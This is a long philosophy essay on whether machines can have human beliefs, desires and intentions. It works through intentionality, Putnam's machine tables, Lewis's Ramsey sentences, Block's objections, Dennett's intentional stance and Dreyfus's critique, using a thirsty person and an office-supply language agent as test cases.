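# Can machines have human beliefs, desires and intentions? The answers of functionalism and of embodied, embedded and enactive theories of mind

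## What the question asks

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the middle of the twentieth century over whether a machine could believe, want or intend anything in the way people do. Functionalists identify a mental state by its functional role, that is, by what causes it and what it causes, and they conclude that a machine with the right organization could have beliefs, desires and intentions. Embodied, embedded and enactive theorists reply that a body, its surroundings, life itself or a shared practice helps to make up such states, and they disagree about which of these a machine could have. The question has become more pressing with chatbots and software agents that answer questions, draw up plans and spend money. Much of the disagreement, however, arises because people use the same words for different things.

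### Belief, desire and intention

In philosophy, "intentionality" means aboutness and has little to do with doing things on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* describes it as the power of minds and mental states to represent objects, their features and how things stand in the world, and traces the modern discussion to Franz Brentano's work of 1874. An intentional state is a mental state that is about something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a belief that it is rainy today, which is about the weather, and a desire that a mosquito buzz off, which is about the mosquito and its possible departure.

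The content of an intentional state is what it represents. English usually expresses content with a "that" clause. If Ava believes that the bottle is in the fridge, the clause gives the content of her belief, and she could have a hope or a doubt with the same content. The object of a state is the thing it is about, which need not exist, since people admire Sherlock Holmes. Two states can also have the same object but different contents. Hesperus and Phosphorus are two names for one planet, but someone who does not know this can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is.

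Since a belief and a desire can share a content, something besides content must separate them. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in 1957 with a shopping list. A customer uses the list as instructions, while a detective uses a list with the same words to record what the customer buys. If the bag doesn't match the customer's list, the customer has made a mistake in shopping, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective should correct the list. John Searle built on this example in 1983, attributing opposite "directions of fit" to beliefs and desires. A belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit, meaning that its function is to match the facts, so a mismatch is a fault in the belief. A desire has a world-to-mind direction of fit, so if Ava wants a bottle in the fridge and there is none, her desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken.

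Intentions have the same direction of fit as desires. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* notes that they are also close to desires to do things, and to beliefs. An intention adds commitment to a plan. Ava can rationally want to spend Friday at the sea and also want to spend it at work, but she cannot sensibly intend both once she sees that she cannot do both. Forming an intention settles the matter for the time being. She then looks for means, rules out options that would get in the way, and keeps the intention until she carries it out or finds a reason to reconsider.

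Two everyday examples can serve as test cases for every theory in the dispute. In one, Ava comes home thirsty and goes to the fridge because she wants a drink and believes there is a bottle inside. In the other, she has borrowed fifty pounds from a colleague and intends to repay the debt on Friday, so she leaves the money in her account although she would rather spend it. Thirst has an obvious bodily side. The debt depends on other people and on money, and it could not exist without a practice of lending and owing.

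The machine to compare with Ava is a language agent, which is a language model run in a loop with memory, tools and a task. This one manages supplies for a small office. It orders coffee and bottled water when stock runs low, and it pays suppliers' invoices when they are due. Does it want the water to arrive? Does it intend to pay on Friday? The parallel with Ava is imperfect, because the agent doesn't drink the water and the office owes the money. But the agent's behaviour looks enough like wanting and intending that a theory should explain what, if anything, is missing.

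### Consciousness as a further condition

At this point, some philosophers would ask whether the agent is conscious. Searle (1992) held that a state is genuinely mental only if it is available to consciousness, and Galen Strawson (1994) took conscious experience to be the criterion of the mental. Both thought that intentionality derives from consciousness. This view is now called the phenomenal intentionality theory, where "phenomenal" refers to what it is like to be in a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* contrasts it with theories that explain intentionality by causal relations, information or functional roles.

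This theory has difficulty with states that nobody is experiencing. Someone thinking about lunch still believes that grass is green, and it is hard to see which experience that belief could consist of. For this reason, *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, a 2023 philosophy blog post, calls the theory a nonstarter as a general account.

The objection counts against a strict version of the theory more than against a moderate one. The same entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the moderate version, which allows intentional states to lack any conscious character as long as they are at least partly grounded in states that have one.

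If the phenomenal theorists are right, a machine with no conscious states has no beliefs, whatever its functional organization or body. But whether machines are conscious is a separate question with its own theories and evidence, and functionalists and their embodied critics can disagree about the body's role in wanting a drink without settling it. Concluding that a machine has beliefs does not imply that it feels anything. For anyone who accepts the phenomenal theory, that conclusion holds only if the machine is conscious.

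### Three readings of "human"

"Can a machine have human beliefs?" has at least three meanings. On the general reading, the question is whether a machine can have beliefs at all. Most people would grant that a dog believes its dinner is in the bowl, but they don't suppose that its mind is otherwise like theirs. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes a proposal by David Chalmers that fits this reading. Chalmers recommends looking inside language models for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that broadly resemble belief and desire but need not share the specific properties these have in humans.

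The content reading is stricter, because it requires a state with the same content as a human one, made up of the same concepts. The dog may have a belief about the bowl and still have no concept of crockery. The office agent may keep perfect track of which invoices the office has paid without having Ava's concept of a debt. Keeping track of the same object is not enough, because two beliefs about one object can differ in content, as beliefs about Hesperus and Phosphorus do even though both names refer to Venus.

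On the full reading, the machine's state must share all the bodily and cultural parts of the human one. If a dry mouth and a practised reach for the tap are parts of Ava's desire, then the machine's desire must include them too, along with whatever her upbringing contributed to her sense of what she owes. Applied strictly, this standard would imply that many other people don't share Ava's mental states either, because their bodies and upbringings differ from hers.

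A machine could meet the general reading but not the full one. Suppose that a belief is a state that responds to evidence and combines with goals to guide action. When invoice 41 arrives, the agent records it as unpaid and therefore schedules a transfer. When the bank confirms the transfer, the agent updates the record and does not pay again. On this definition, the agent believed that invoice 41 was unpaid and then changed its mind. Yet it has no body or upbringing, so its state lacks any bodily or cultural parts that a human bookkeeper's belief may have. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the agent and still disagree about whether it has "human beliefs".

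The argument depends on this supposition, which an enactivist will reject. Enactivists hold that wanting something is part of sense-making, in which an organism treats things as good or bad for its own continuation. If every desire involves sense-making, a machine without it has no desires on the general reading either. The substantive disagreement is over which features of Ava's desire make it a desire and which merely make it a human one.

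### Causes, parts and the four Es

Flour is part of a loaf of bread, whereas the oven's heat only causes it to bake. Philosophers use the term "constitution" for being part of what a thing is, as opposed to causing or supporting it. There would be no bread if either the flour or the heat were missing. Similarly, if a mental state disappears when a bodily process stops, that alone does not show whether the process caused the state or was part of it.

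This matters a lot for machines. If Ava's dry mouth only causes her desire for a drink, some other cause might produce the same desire in a thing without a mouth. If the dry mouth is part of the desire, a machine can have that desire only if it has a dry mouth or, as a functionalist will say, something else that plays the same role.

Theorists who look beyond the brain often go under the collective name "4E", after four adjectives:

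- Cognition is embodied if it depends on, or partly consists of, processes in the body beyond the brain.
- It is embedded if it depends on the structure of the physical and social surroundings.
- It is extended if it partly consists of things outside the body, such as a notebook.
- It is enactive if it arises from the activity by which an organism sustains itself and regulates its dealings with its surroundings.

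According to Gallagher's *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition*, an embedded approach holds that the environment only causally influences cognition, whereas extended and enactive theorists often claim that environmental factors sometimes help to constitute it. If Ava puts a reminder about the fifty pounds in her phone, an embedded theorist can say that the reminder helps her keep her intention, and an extended theorist can also ask whether it is part of the intention.

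"Embodied" covers very different commitments. Gallagher adopts a distinction between weak and strong embodiment. Defenders of weak embodiment explain cognition by representations of the body in the brain, and in Alvin Goldman's version the actual body plays a marginal role. Defenders of strong embodiment give a significant role to the body outside the nervous system. A computer could presumably store a representation of a body, so weak embodiment would be far easier for a machine to achieve. Lawrence Shapiro also distinguishes the body's contribution to the process of cognition from its contribution to content. A bodily contribution to content would matter even on the content reading of the question, because a machine without the relevant body might then lack some human concepts.

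### What in the machine would have the belief

A language model is an artificial neural network, a computational system whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The training text often runs to trillions of words. Given "To be or not to", the model might assign the highest probability to "be". As Millière and Buckner explain, a model trained only this way continues text well but follows instructions badly, so developers train it further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers. To answer, the model generates a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

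A language agent puts such a model inside a loop. A surrounding program supplies a task, stored notes and a set of tools, such as a search engine or a payment service. When the model writes a request for a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Engineers call the whole arrangement an agent, but that doesn't show that it is an intentional agent. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) defines an intentional agent as an entity that can act in a goal-directed manner on the basis of intentional states such as beliefs and desires. The dispute is over whether the office system has any such states.

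Suppose that the system writes, "I intend to pay invoice 41 on Friday." *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) lists a model, a service, a character, a session and a conversational role as things that "I" could refer to. It sensibly requires anyone who infers a mental state from such a report to specify the bearer, the thing that supposedly has that state.

- The trained weights are the same for every user and stay the same throughout a conversation.
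- One running conversation is the model at work on a single exchange, whichever computers do the processing.
- A persona, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, define it, is a stable and reidentifiable profile of dispositions that one can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits.
- The agent with its tools includes the model, the surrounding program, the stored notes and the payment service.
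- A robot adds sensors, motors and a power supply.

The hardware is hard to treat as the bearer of beliefs and desires because, as Beckmann and Butlin point out, one server may handle the first message of a conversation in New York and another the second in Texas, while a single processor works on many conversations at once. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, rejects both the hardware and the abstract model, and identifies the thing we talk to with a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation. He credits it with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, also from 2026, defends characters as the bearers. It treats the profiles stored in the weights as potential minds, which become actual only when a conversation brings them out. The evidence for and against these proposals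 comes from the study of what happens inside the models.

The choice of bearer affects the answer even before we consider that evidence. Invoice 41 arrived after training had ended, so the weights alone cannot contain a belief that it is unpaid. The running conversation might contain that belief while the invoice remains in its text. If the conversation closes and the only trace of the invoice is a database entry, the best remaining candidate is the agent with its tools, but only if a database entry can be part of a belief. Thirst limits the candidates in another way, because only the robot has a supply of its own that can run low, and that supply is electric charge rather than water.

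## Mental states as functional roles, 1950 to 1980

### Turing's test and the behaviourists

The mathematician Alan Turing opened the modern dispute in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He observed that if the answer depended on how people commonly use the words, finding it would take something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questions.

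Philosophers disagree about what a machine would show by passing the Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) presents Turing as identifying thoughts with internal states defined by their role in producing other states and verbal answers, which would make him an early functionalist. Ned Block, in a text for the MIT course *24.09x Minds and Machines*, treats the test as a behaviourist definition of intelligence. Block's reading seems to describe the test itself better, because the interrogator sees only typed answers. As Block pointed out in 1981, a machine could in principle find those answers in an enormous stored list of conversations and pass without working anything out.

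Behaviourists held that to be in a mental state is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. On this view, "Ava is thirsty" means roughly that she will drink if someone offers her water. But Ava may be thirsty and refuse the water because she believes it is contaminated. Adding "unless she believes the water is contaminated" to the definition would introduce a mental term, which the behaviourist wanted to avoid. The problem is general because, as Block and Fodor put it in 1972, what an organism is disposed to do depends on its beliefs and desires together with its current sensory inputs and memories, so there is little hope of pairing each mental state with its own behaviour.

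Functionalists still defined mental states partly by their links to behaviour, but allowed the definitions to mention other internal states. This looks circular, since beliefs and desires would have to be defined in terms of each other. The theory of computation offered a way to avoid the circularity.

### Putnam's machine tables

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher and logician, published the idea in 1960. According to *Functionalism, machines, and incorrigibility* (2014), he drew an analogy between human mental states and the logical states of a Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a finite list of instructions, called a machine table, which gives an output and the next state for each state and input.

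Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) gives a table for a machine that sells Coke at ten cents a bottle. The machine has two states and accepts two inputs, a nickel (five cents) and a dime (ten cents).

| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Give nothing and go to S2 | Give a Coke and go to S1 |
| Dime | Give a Coke and stay in S1 | Give a Coke and a nickel, and go to S1 |

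Suppose the machine starts in S1. When a customer puts in a nickel, the machine dispenses nothing and goes into S2. When the customer puts in another nickel, it dispenses a Coke and returns to S1. Because the two nickels have different effects, a description of the machine has to mention its states and can't just pair each coin with a response.

But what is S2? It is tempting to call it the machine's memory of having received five cents, but the table contains nothing about memory. It contains only transitions, and these are enough for a definition:

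A machine is in S2 if and only if it has two states, P and Q, such that

- in P, a nickel produces nothing and puts it in Q, while a dime produces a Coke and leaves it in P;
- in Q, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel, and either coin puts it in P;
- and it is now in Q.

The names "S1" and "S2" no longer appear on the right-hand side. Each state is defined by its relations to the other state, the coins and the bottles, and the circularity is harmless because the definition introduces both states at once. P and Q could be positions of a lever or voltages in a circuit. As a crude picture of functionalism, Block suggests thinking of S1 as a desire for a dime and S2 as a desire for a nickel. He adds that no functionalist would claim that a Coke machine desires anything; the functionalist's claim is about far more complicated tables.

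Not everything can count as P and Q. In *What is functionalism?*, Block (1996) imagines someone who shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice and then pairs the water's physical condition at each moment with a state in some table. With enough ingenuity, a person could match the bucket to the table this way. But the table also specifies what would have happened if the input had been different, and there is no reason to think the bucket would have behaved as specified. A system realizes a table only if these conditionals are also true of it.

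Putnam stated his full hypothesis in 1967, using pain as his example and a probabilistic automaton as his model. Such a machine has a table that gives probabilities for its next state and output. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, a reprint of the 1967 paper, sets out four conditions. First, every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton. Second, each such organism has at least one "Description" of the right kind, meaning that its states, inputs and outputs are related as a suitable table specifies. Third, no such organism divides into parts that themselves have Descriptions of that kind. Putnam included this condition so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single feeler of pain. Fourth, each suitable Description picks out a subset of sensory inputs, and the organism feels pain exactly when "some of its sensory inputs are in that subset".

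Putnam admitted that his requirement that an organism be a probabilistic automaton is empty, since everything is one under some description. His hypothesis therefore depends on the kind of organization he had in mind. It should include something like a preference function, which ranks outcomes, and something like an inductive logic, which lets the organism learn from experience. It should also include "pain sensors", organs that normally signal damage to the body or dangerous temperatures and pressures.

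The founding statement of functionalism does give the body a place. Putnam attributed pain to the whole organism, and he assumed that a Description specifies how its sense organs and motor organs are physically built, leaving open only what lies between them. This is hard to reconcile with his other aim, a theory that covers people, octopuses and extraterrestrial life, because their organs differ as much as their brains do. He did not explain how to describe the organs in a way that would fit them all.

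Another weakness of the machine model is that a machine is in exactly one state of its table at any moment, whereas Ava is thirsty, believes there is a bottle in the fridge and intends to repay fifty pounds, all at the same time. A state of the table would have to correspond to her whole mind. Most later functionalists therefore turned to a method that defines her states separately.

### Lewis's method

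The philosopher David Lewis introduced the method with a detective story. A detective tells people gathered in a drawing room that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z, but they understand the story because the names stand for whichever three people did these things. If they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did them, and that no other three people did, they must conclude that X is Plum, because this follows from what they have learned.

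Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, proposes to treat words such as "belief" and "pain" like the detective's X, Y and Z, with everyday psychology in place of the detective's story. The method applies to Ava's drink as follows.

Begin by collecting platitudes about how mental states relate to sensory stimuli, to bodily responses and to one another. Lewis admits only what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. A short list might include these:

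- Going without water tends to cause thirst.
- Thirst tends to cause a desire for a drink.
- Light from a bottle in the fridge, on reaching a person's eyes, tends to cause the belief that there is a bottle in the fridge.
- That desire and that belief together tend to make the person's legs carry her to the fridge and her hand lift the bottle to her mouth.
- Swallowing water tends to end thirst.

Join them into one long sentence. Then replace each mental term with a variable, using x for thirst, y for the desire and z for the belief, and put "there are" in front. The result is called a Ramsey sentence, after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey:

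*There are states x, y and z such that going without water tends to cause x; x tends to cause y; light from a bottle in the fridge, on reaching a person's eyes, tends to cause z; y and z together tend to make her legs carry her to the fridge and her hand lift the bottle to her mouth; and swallowing water tends to end x.*

If T stands for everything after "such that", the sentence is ∃x∃y∃z T(x, y, z), which contains no mental words. On the resulting definition, Ava wants a drink if and only if exactly one trio of states fits T in her case and she is in the second state in that trio.

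The last step is empirical. Suppose physiologists discover that a neural state fills the second place in Ava. By definition, her desire is whatever fills that place, so her desire is that neural state. In a robot, an electronic state might fill it. Lewis identifies the desire with the state that fills the role, so Ava's desire is a neural state and the robot's is an electronic one. Block compares this view to lotteries, where the winning number may be 17 in one and 596 in another. Other functionalists identify the desire with the more abstract property of having some state that fills the role, which Ava and the robot would share. On either view, the two have something in common that makes it right to say that both want a drink.

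A list that mentioned every belief separately would never end, so Lewis treats belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers. The platitudes then become general. For any p, someone who wants p and believes that an action will bring p about tends to perform the action, unless she wants something else more.

Some of the platitudes may be wrong, so Lewis recommends a looser definition that requires only most of them to be true. He also allows a term to name the state that comes nearest to filling its role, provided it comes near enough. This matters a great deal for machines, though he does not apply it to them. He says that the mental terms "stand or fall together", because one theory introduces all of them. A machine with no thirst, pain or fatigue fails to satisfy many everyday platitudes, and it is unclear whether it comes near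 enough to have beliefs. A smaller theory could define belief and desire without the bodily states, but someone would have to decide which platitudes are essential to believing and wanting, and Lewis's method does not settle that.

### Whose psychology fixes the roles

Lewis's position is a version of analytic functionalism, the view that everyday psychology determines the roles of mental states. Psychofunctionalists, including Jerry Fodor, use scientific psychology instead. Both take a theory, replace its mental terms with variables and look for the states that satisfy the result, but their theories differ in how much they require of those states.

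Memory shows the contrast between everyday and scientific psychology. According to everyday psychology, people usually remember striking events and forget dull ones. A psychologist might explain forgetting by a "memory trace" that decays faster or slower under stress. A machine that never forgot a striking event and dropped dull ones at random might fit the everyday description, but it would fit the scientific theory only if something in it decayed in the same pattern.

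Analytic functionalism therefore requires less of a machine's inner workings. Block later used Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, to illustrate the difference. In *Introduction*, their essay on Block's philosophy of mind, Pautz and Stoljar report that Block stipulates that Data matches human beings only in the causal relations that common sense recognizes. An analytic functionalist has to grant Data every mental state that his functional organization matches. A psychofunctionalist would first ask how Data's memory and reasoning work, and might then deny that he has those states.

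Psychofunctionalism has some claim to be the more accurate theory, since scientists can draw distinctions that everyday psychology misses, such as that between depression and listlessness. But Block objects that it is too strict. He imagines that we meet Martians who enjoy our films, write novels and argue with us in philosophy journals. Psychologists from the two planets then discover that Martian minds work quite differently underneath, storing much less than ours and computing much more. Psychofunctionalism would imply that the Martians never believed or enjoyed anything. Block calls that "crude human chauvinism", and he seems right about belief at least. He considers a universal psychology that would cover every creature with a mind, but nobody can build one without first deciding which creatures to include.

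### Different matter, same state

Functionalists' main argument against identifying mental states with brain states was multiple realizability, the thesis that one kind of mental state can exist in physically different systems. Putnam pointed out that if pain is a certain physical-chemical state of the brain, that state must be possible in the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses, and impossible in the brain of any creature that cannot feel pain. The same must hold for every other psychological state. If even one such state, such as hunger, can occur in both a mammal and an octopus but with different physical states, the brain-state theory "has collapsed". Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a case exists.

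Putnam dismissed as ad hoc the possible reply that hunger is the brain state "mammalian hunger-state or octopus hunger-state". Functionalists have to claim that no interesting physical property is common to all and only the things in a given mental state. Observing that minds could be made of different materials isn't enough to establish this. Block notes that objects of wood, metal and glass can share a temperature, which is a physical magnitude. The evidence for the functionalist claim is mostly that nobody can think of a plausible candidate for the shared property.

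Fodor applied the argument more widely in 1974. Economists have laws about monetary exchanges, but some exchanges involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills and some a signed cheque. Ava could likewise pay her debt with banknotes or by bank transfer. No physical description picks out all monetary exchanges, and economics does not need one. Fodor expected that psychology would not need such descriptions of mental states either.

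The argument shows that a machine's lack of neurons does not disqualify it from having beliefs and desires, but it does not show that silicon can play the roles of those states. It relies on the premise that different physical structures can perform the same mental functions, which Lawrence Shapiro later attacked.

### Block's dilemma

Block identified two opposite faults in theories of mind. A theory is "liberal" if it attributes mental states to things that have none, and "chauvinist" if it denies them to things that have them. Functionalists had charged behaviourists with liberalism and brain-state theorists with chauvinism. Block replied that functionalists could not avoid both faults at once, and he traced the problem to the system's inputs and outputs.

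A functional definition leaves out mental words but keeps words for inputs and outputs, which in the sentence about Ava's drink were eyes, legs, a hand and a mouth. One can easily imagine a snake-like creature that has a mind but no arms or legs. Block also imagines creatures that communicate and handle objects by emitting strong magnetic fields. None of these creatures could satisfy the sentence about Ava. Psychofunctionalists who describe inputs and outputs as neural impulses face the same problem, because their definition rules out everything without neurons, including machines.

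A functionalist could describe inputs and outputs more abstractly, listing them just as input 1, input 2, output 1 and so on, and requiring only that they stand in the right causal relations to the system's states. The definition would then no longer exclude Martians or machines, but it would include far too much. Block imagines a wealthy sheik who gains control of Bolivia's economy and arranges its finances to match his own functional organization. Credits and debits serve as inputs and outputs, and the states can be any economic magnitudes, such as the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. Under the abstract definition, the economy would then have the sheik's beliefs and desires. Block takes it as given that no economy, "no matter how it is distorted by powerful hobbyists", could have mental states.

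The requirement that ruled out the bucket of water does not rule out this case, because the sheik is assumed to have set things up so that the right transitions would follow from any input.

Functionalists could avoid the difficulty about limbs by describing outputs as actions, such as fetching a drink, which a snake, a magnetic creature and Ava can all do. But this would break their promise to define the mental in non-mental terms, because fetching is done on purpose and so assumes a mind. Block allows that one could write a separate definition for each species and join them with "or", but the list would not explain what the creatures on it have in common, and functionalists had mocked brain-state theorists for the same move.

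He also argues that no physical description could succeed. His example is someone so badly burned that she can communicate only through the electrical activity of her brain, thinking an exciting thought for a dot in Morse code and a dull thought for a dash. Her brain is then part of her output device. If, as multiple realizability implies, no single physical description fits the brain states of all thinkers, then none fits all their outputs either.

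Block presented this as a burden-of-proof argument, not a refutation, which is about the right strength. A functionalist can reasonably hope for descriptions at a middle level, such as "information about where water is" or "movement that brings water nearer". These descriptions may turn out to rely on mental notions, but Block has not shown that they must. Some functionalists count the objects that one sees and handles among the inputs and outputs, which gives mental states a wide role, a functional role that includes things outside the system. A language agent faces the dilemma immediately, however, because its inputs and outputs are text and requests to other programs. A definition that mentions hands and mouths excludes the agent regardless of how it works, while one that mentions only numbered inputs and outputs may include both the agent and Bolivia's economy.

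### The population of China

Block thought that even if functionalists could describe inputs and outputs correctly, they would still face a difficulty about what happens between them. He imagines a body like yours with a crowd of little men in its head instead of a brain. Lights show them the signals from the sense organs, buttons send signals to the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the current state. Each man carries out one entry of a machine table that describes you. For example, one man's only job is to press button 191 and change the card to M when the card reads G and light 17 goes on.

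In the larger version, the government of China persuades a billion citizens to do this work for an hour. They communicate with one another and with an artificial body by two-way radio, and satellites show everyone the current state. If the table is adequate, the whole arrangement is functionally equivalent to you for that hour. Block thought there was at least a strong doubt about whether it would have a mind, and above all about whether it would feel anything. John Searle's Chinese room of 1980, in which one man follows rules, raises a similar doubt about understanding.

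One functionalist reply was that the system would be too slow to converse with anybody. Block answers that we might meet intelligent beings whom we could understand only with time-lapse photography, and we would not call them mindless for that. Another reply appeals to Putnam's condition that a thing that feels pain has no parts that could feel pain on their own. This rules out China, but Block thinks it rules out too much. He imagines people far smaller than our elementary particles, who fly spaceships that behave exactly like electrons and protons. If you moved to their part of the universe and ate food made of these ships, you would eventually consist mostly of little people, but you would presumably go on thinking and feeling as before.

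Functionalists can also attack the intuition by pointing out that a lump of grey tissue does not look capable of experience either. Block replies that we know from our own case that brains can have experiences, and we have no such evidence about crowds. Paul and Patricia Churchland objected to the numbers, arguing that a table adequate to the complexity of a mind would need at least 10^30,000,000 little men (reported in Sayan 1987, *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*). Nobody can picture such a crowd, so intuitions about a mere billion people carry little weight. Their objection seems good against Block's version with one person per table entry. It has less force against a version in which each person imitates one neuron, although Block himself found the intuition weaker there.

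The case is a much weaker objection to functionalism about belief than to functionalism about feeling, as Block acknowledges. If the crowd reproduces your psychology in detail, and not just its everyday outline, then every true psychological theory about you is also true of the crowd. Perhaps, as Fodor suggested, remembering something consists in having stored a sentence-like symbol that expresses it. If one of the men has stored the right symbol, there is reason to say that the system remembers. Block adds that two people might see colours in opposite ways and yet behave identically, but it is hard to see how two people could differ in believing p and not q without ever behaving differently. He concludes that belief depends on functional organization in a way that feeling may not. This is a considerable concession from functionalism's best-known critic, and it applies to machines as well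 as crowds.

### Beliefs as the best interpretation

Interpretationists respond to these troubles by no longer looking for inner states that fill roles. They hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict and rationalize its behaviour. Daniel Dennett set out his version in *Intentional Systems* (1971), with a chess-playing computer as his example. An opponent could predict its next move from the physics of its circuits, which is hopeless in practice, or from its program, which is laborious. Most opponents instead assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and can see the board, and they ask what the best move would be.

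Dennett called this method of prediction the intentional stance. An observer who adopts it towards Ava treats her as a rational agent. The observer works out what she ought to believe, given where she is and what she has seen, and what she ought to want, given her needs and circumstances. Ava put a bottle in the fridge this morning, so she believes it is there. She has been walking in the heat, so she wants a drink. The observer then predicts that she will do what serves her wants if her beliefs are true, and so expects her to go to the fridge.

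The assumption of rationality connects beliefs to behaviour. Without it, any belief would fit any action. If Ava were irrational enough, her walk to the fridge would be consistent with her wanting to avoid drinks and believing that the fridge is full of them. Donald Davidson reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s by considering an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language. The interpreter notices that the speaker holds a certain sentence true whenever it is raining nearby. The sentence probably means that it is raining, but only if the speaker is usually right about the weather. If her beliefs could be wildly false, the sentence could mean anything. An interpreter must therefore assume that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent. Davidson called this the principle of charity and thought that an interpreter could not find any beliefs without it. Unlike Dennett, he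 also held that only a creature with language can have beliefs, which excludes dogs.

In 1971 Dennett wrote that something counts as an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies" of a person who wants to explain or predict its behavior. This makes belief sound as if it depends on the observer, but he later emphasized that the intentional stance picks out real patterns. A passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* contrasts a Martian, who calculates the physical path of every event, with an Earthling, who predicts what people will do from their beliefs and desires. The Earthling's success would look miraculous to anyone without the intentional stance, and the Martian has missed a real pattern.

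In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett raises the worry that the same pattern is present in a thermostat. We could say that the thermostat closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65 and thought that closing the switch would help. Dennett largely accepts that the thermostat has such beliefs and desires, and denies that this is absurd. He sees no sharp line between a thermostat and a person. They differ in how much the intentional stance predicts and in how closely their states are tied to particular things in the world. A simple thermostat's "belief" hardly concerns temperature, since the same device, connected differently, could regulate the water in a tank. As the thermostat gains more ways to sense and heat the room, and the ability to order more fuel, fewer alternative interpretations fit. At some point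 it becomes natural to say that it has beliefs about this room, though there is no exact moment when it acquires its first real belief.

Bennett wanted a firmer test for when to attribute desires. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, and no single physiological mechanism covers exactly those cases. Saying that it wants food unifies them. A single mechanism covers everything the thermostat does, so saying that it wants something adds nothing. Bennett's condition seems an improvement because it explains why the thermostat is a trivial case without relying on how many predictions somebody finds useful. Dennett's gradualism still appeals to people who study machines. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online essay on AI safety, recommends that researchers ask how far it makes sense to treat a system as an agent instead of debating whether it is one.

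Interpretationists and functionalists disagree about Block's machine, which converses by looking up replies in a stored list of conversations. An interpretationist who attends only to behaviour has to count the machine as a believer if its behaviour is as predictable from beliefs and desires as a person's. A functionalist can deny that it has beliefs, because the list contains no states that interact as beliefs and desires do.

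### Wanting a drink and owing a debt

All these theories attribute a desire for a drink to Ava but not to the office agent. Putnam would not count an animal as thirsty unless its behaviour seemed directed towards drinking and ended in "satiation for liquid", and nothing the agent does leads to drinking. It might instead desire that bottled water be in stock. A low count in the stock record puts the system in a state that, together with a record of who sells water, leads to an order and ends when the delivery arrives. An analytic functionalist can call this state a desire, provided that the definition doesn't require hands and mouths and that the agent fits the rest of everyday psychology closely enough. An interpretationist can do so with fewer conditions. The agent orders from another supplier when the usual one has run out, and reduces the order when half the staff are on holiday, so the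 attribution provides some of the unification that Bennett required. A psychofunctionalist would want to know what happens inside the language model, and philosophers writing before 1980 had no such system to examine.

A robot that looks for a socket when its battery runs low is in a state closer to thirst. The state arises from the robot's own need, causes it to search and ends when the need is met. A functionalist could say that the robot wants electricity. Calling this state thirst would leave water out of thirst's functional role, and water is what distinguishes thirst from other needs.

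The general shape of Ava's intention to repay fifty pounds is easier for a machine to match. The agent schedules a payment for Friday, declines a purchase that would leave too little in the account, and keeps to the plan unless the supplier withdraws the invoice. In everyday psychology these are marks of an intention, so analytic functionalists and interpretationists both have good reason to attribute an intention to pay to the agent. It is harder to establish whether the agent intends to repay a *debt*. The same transfer could be a gift, a bribe or a mistake, and a physical description of inputs and outputs does not distinguish these, so a functionalist has to look at how the state connects with other states. Ava infers that she owes the money because she borrowed it, that she will owe nothing if her colleague forgives the loan, and that paying the wrong person would not settle the debt.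 If the agent's records interact in the same way, functionalists of this period would count that as grounds for saying it has the concept of a debt. Their critics would ask what makes those records about money and creditors.

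## Meaning, grounding and the outside world, 1965 to 1995

The office agent may keep consistent records of invoices, creditors and bottled water, but a functional definition does not obviously explain why the records are about those things. Between 1965 and 1995 this became the main objection to the idea that a programmed computer could have a mind. Functionalists eventually answered it by including the outside world in their definitions. The first sustained criticism, however, was about what computers could do.

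### Relevance, skill and need

Early AI researchers wrote programs that applied explicit rules to explicit lists of facts. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, thought that people manage most of their lives without doing this. Dreyfus (1965) gives the example of betting on horses in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. A bettor normally considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past performance, and a machine restricted to those facts might do better than an average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. Almost any fact could decide some race. A program would never finish checking them all, but if it skips some, it will sometimes miss one that matters.

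Dreyfus argued that adding rules for picking out the relevant facts leads to a regress, because a program that separates the essential from the inessential needs another program to tell it how, unless the programmer draws the distinction. On his view, people stop the regress with their needs, which are often vague at first. Ava might come home feeling that something is wrong and not realize she is thirsty until a drink relieves the feeling. Her need cannot be another piece of data supplied at the start, because it becomes definite only as she deals with it.

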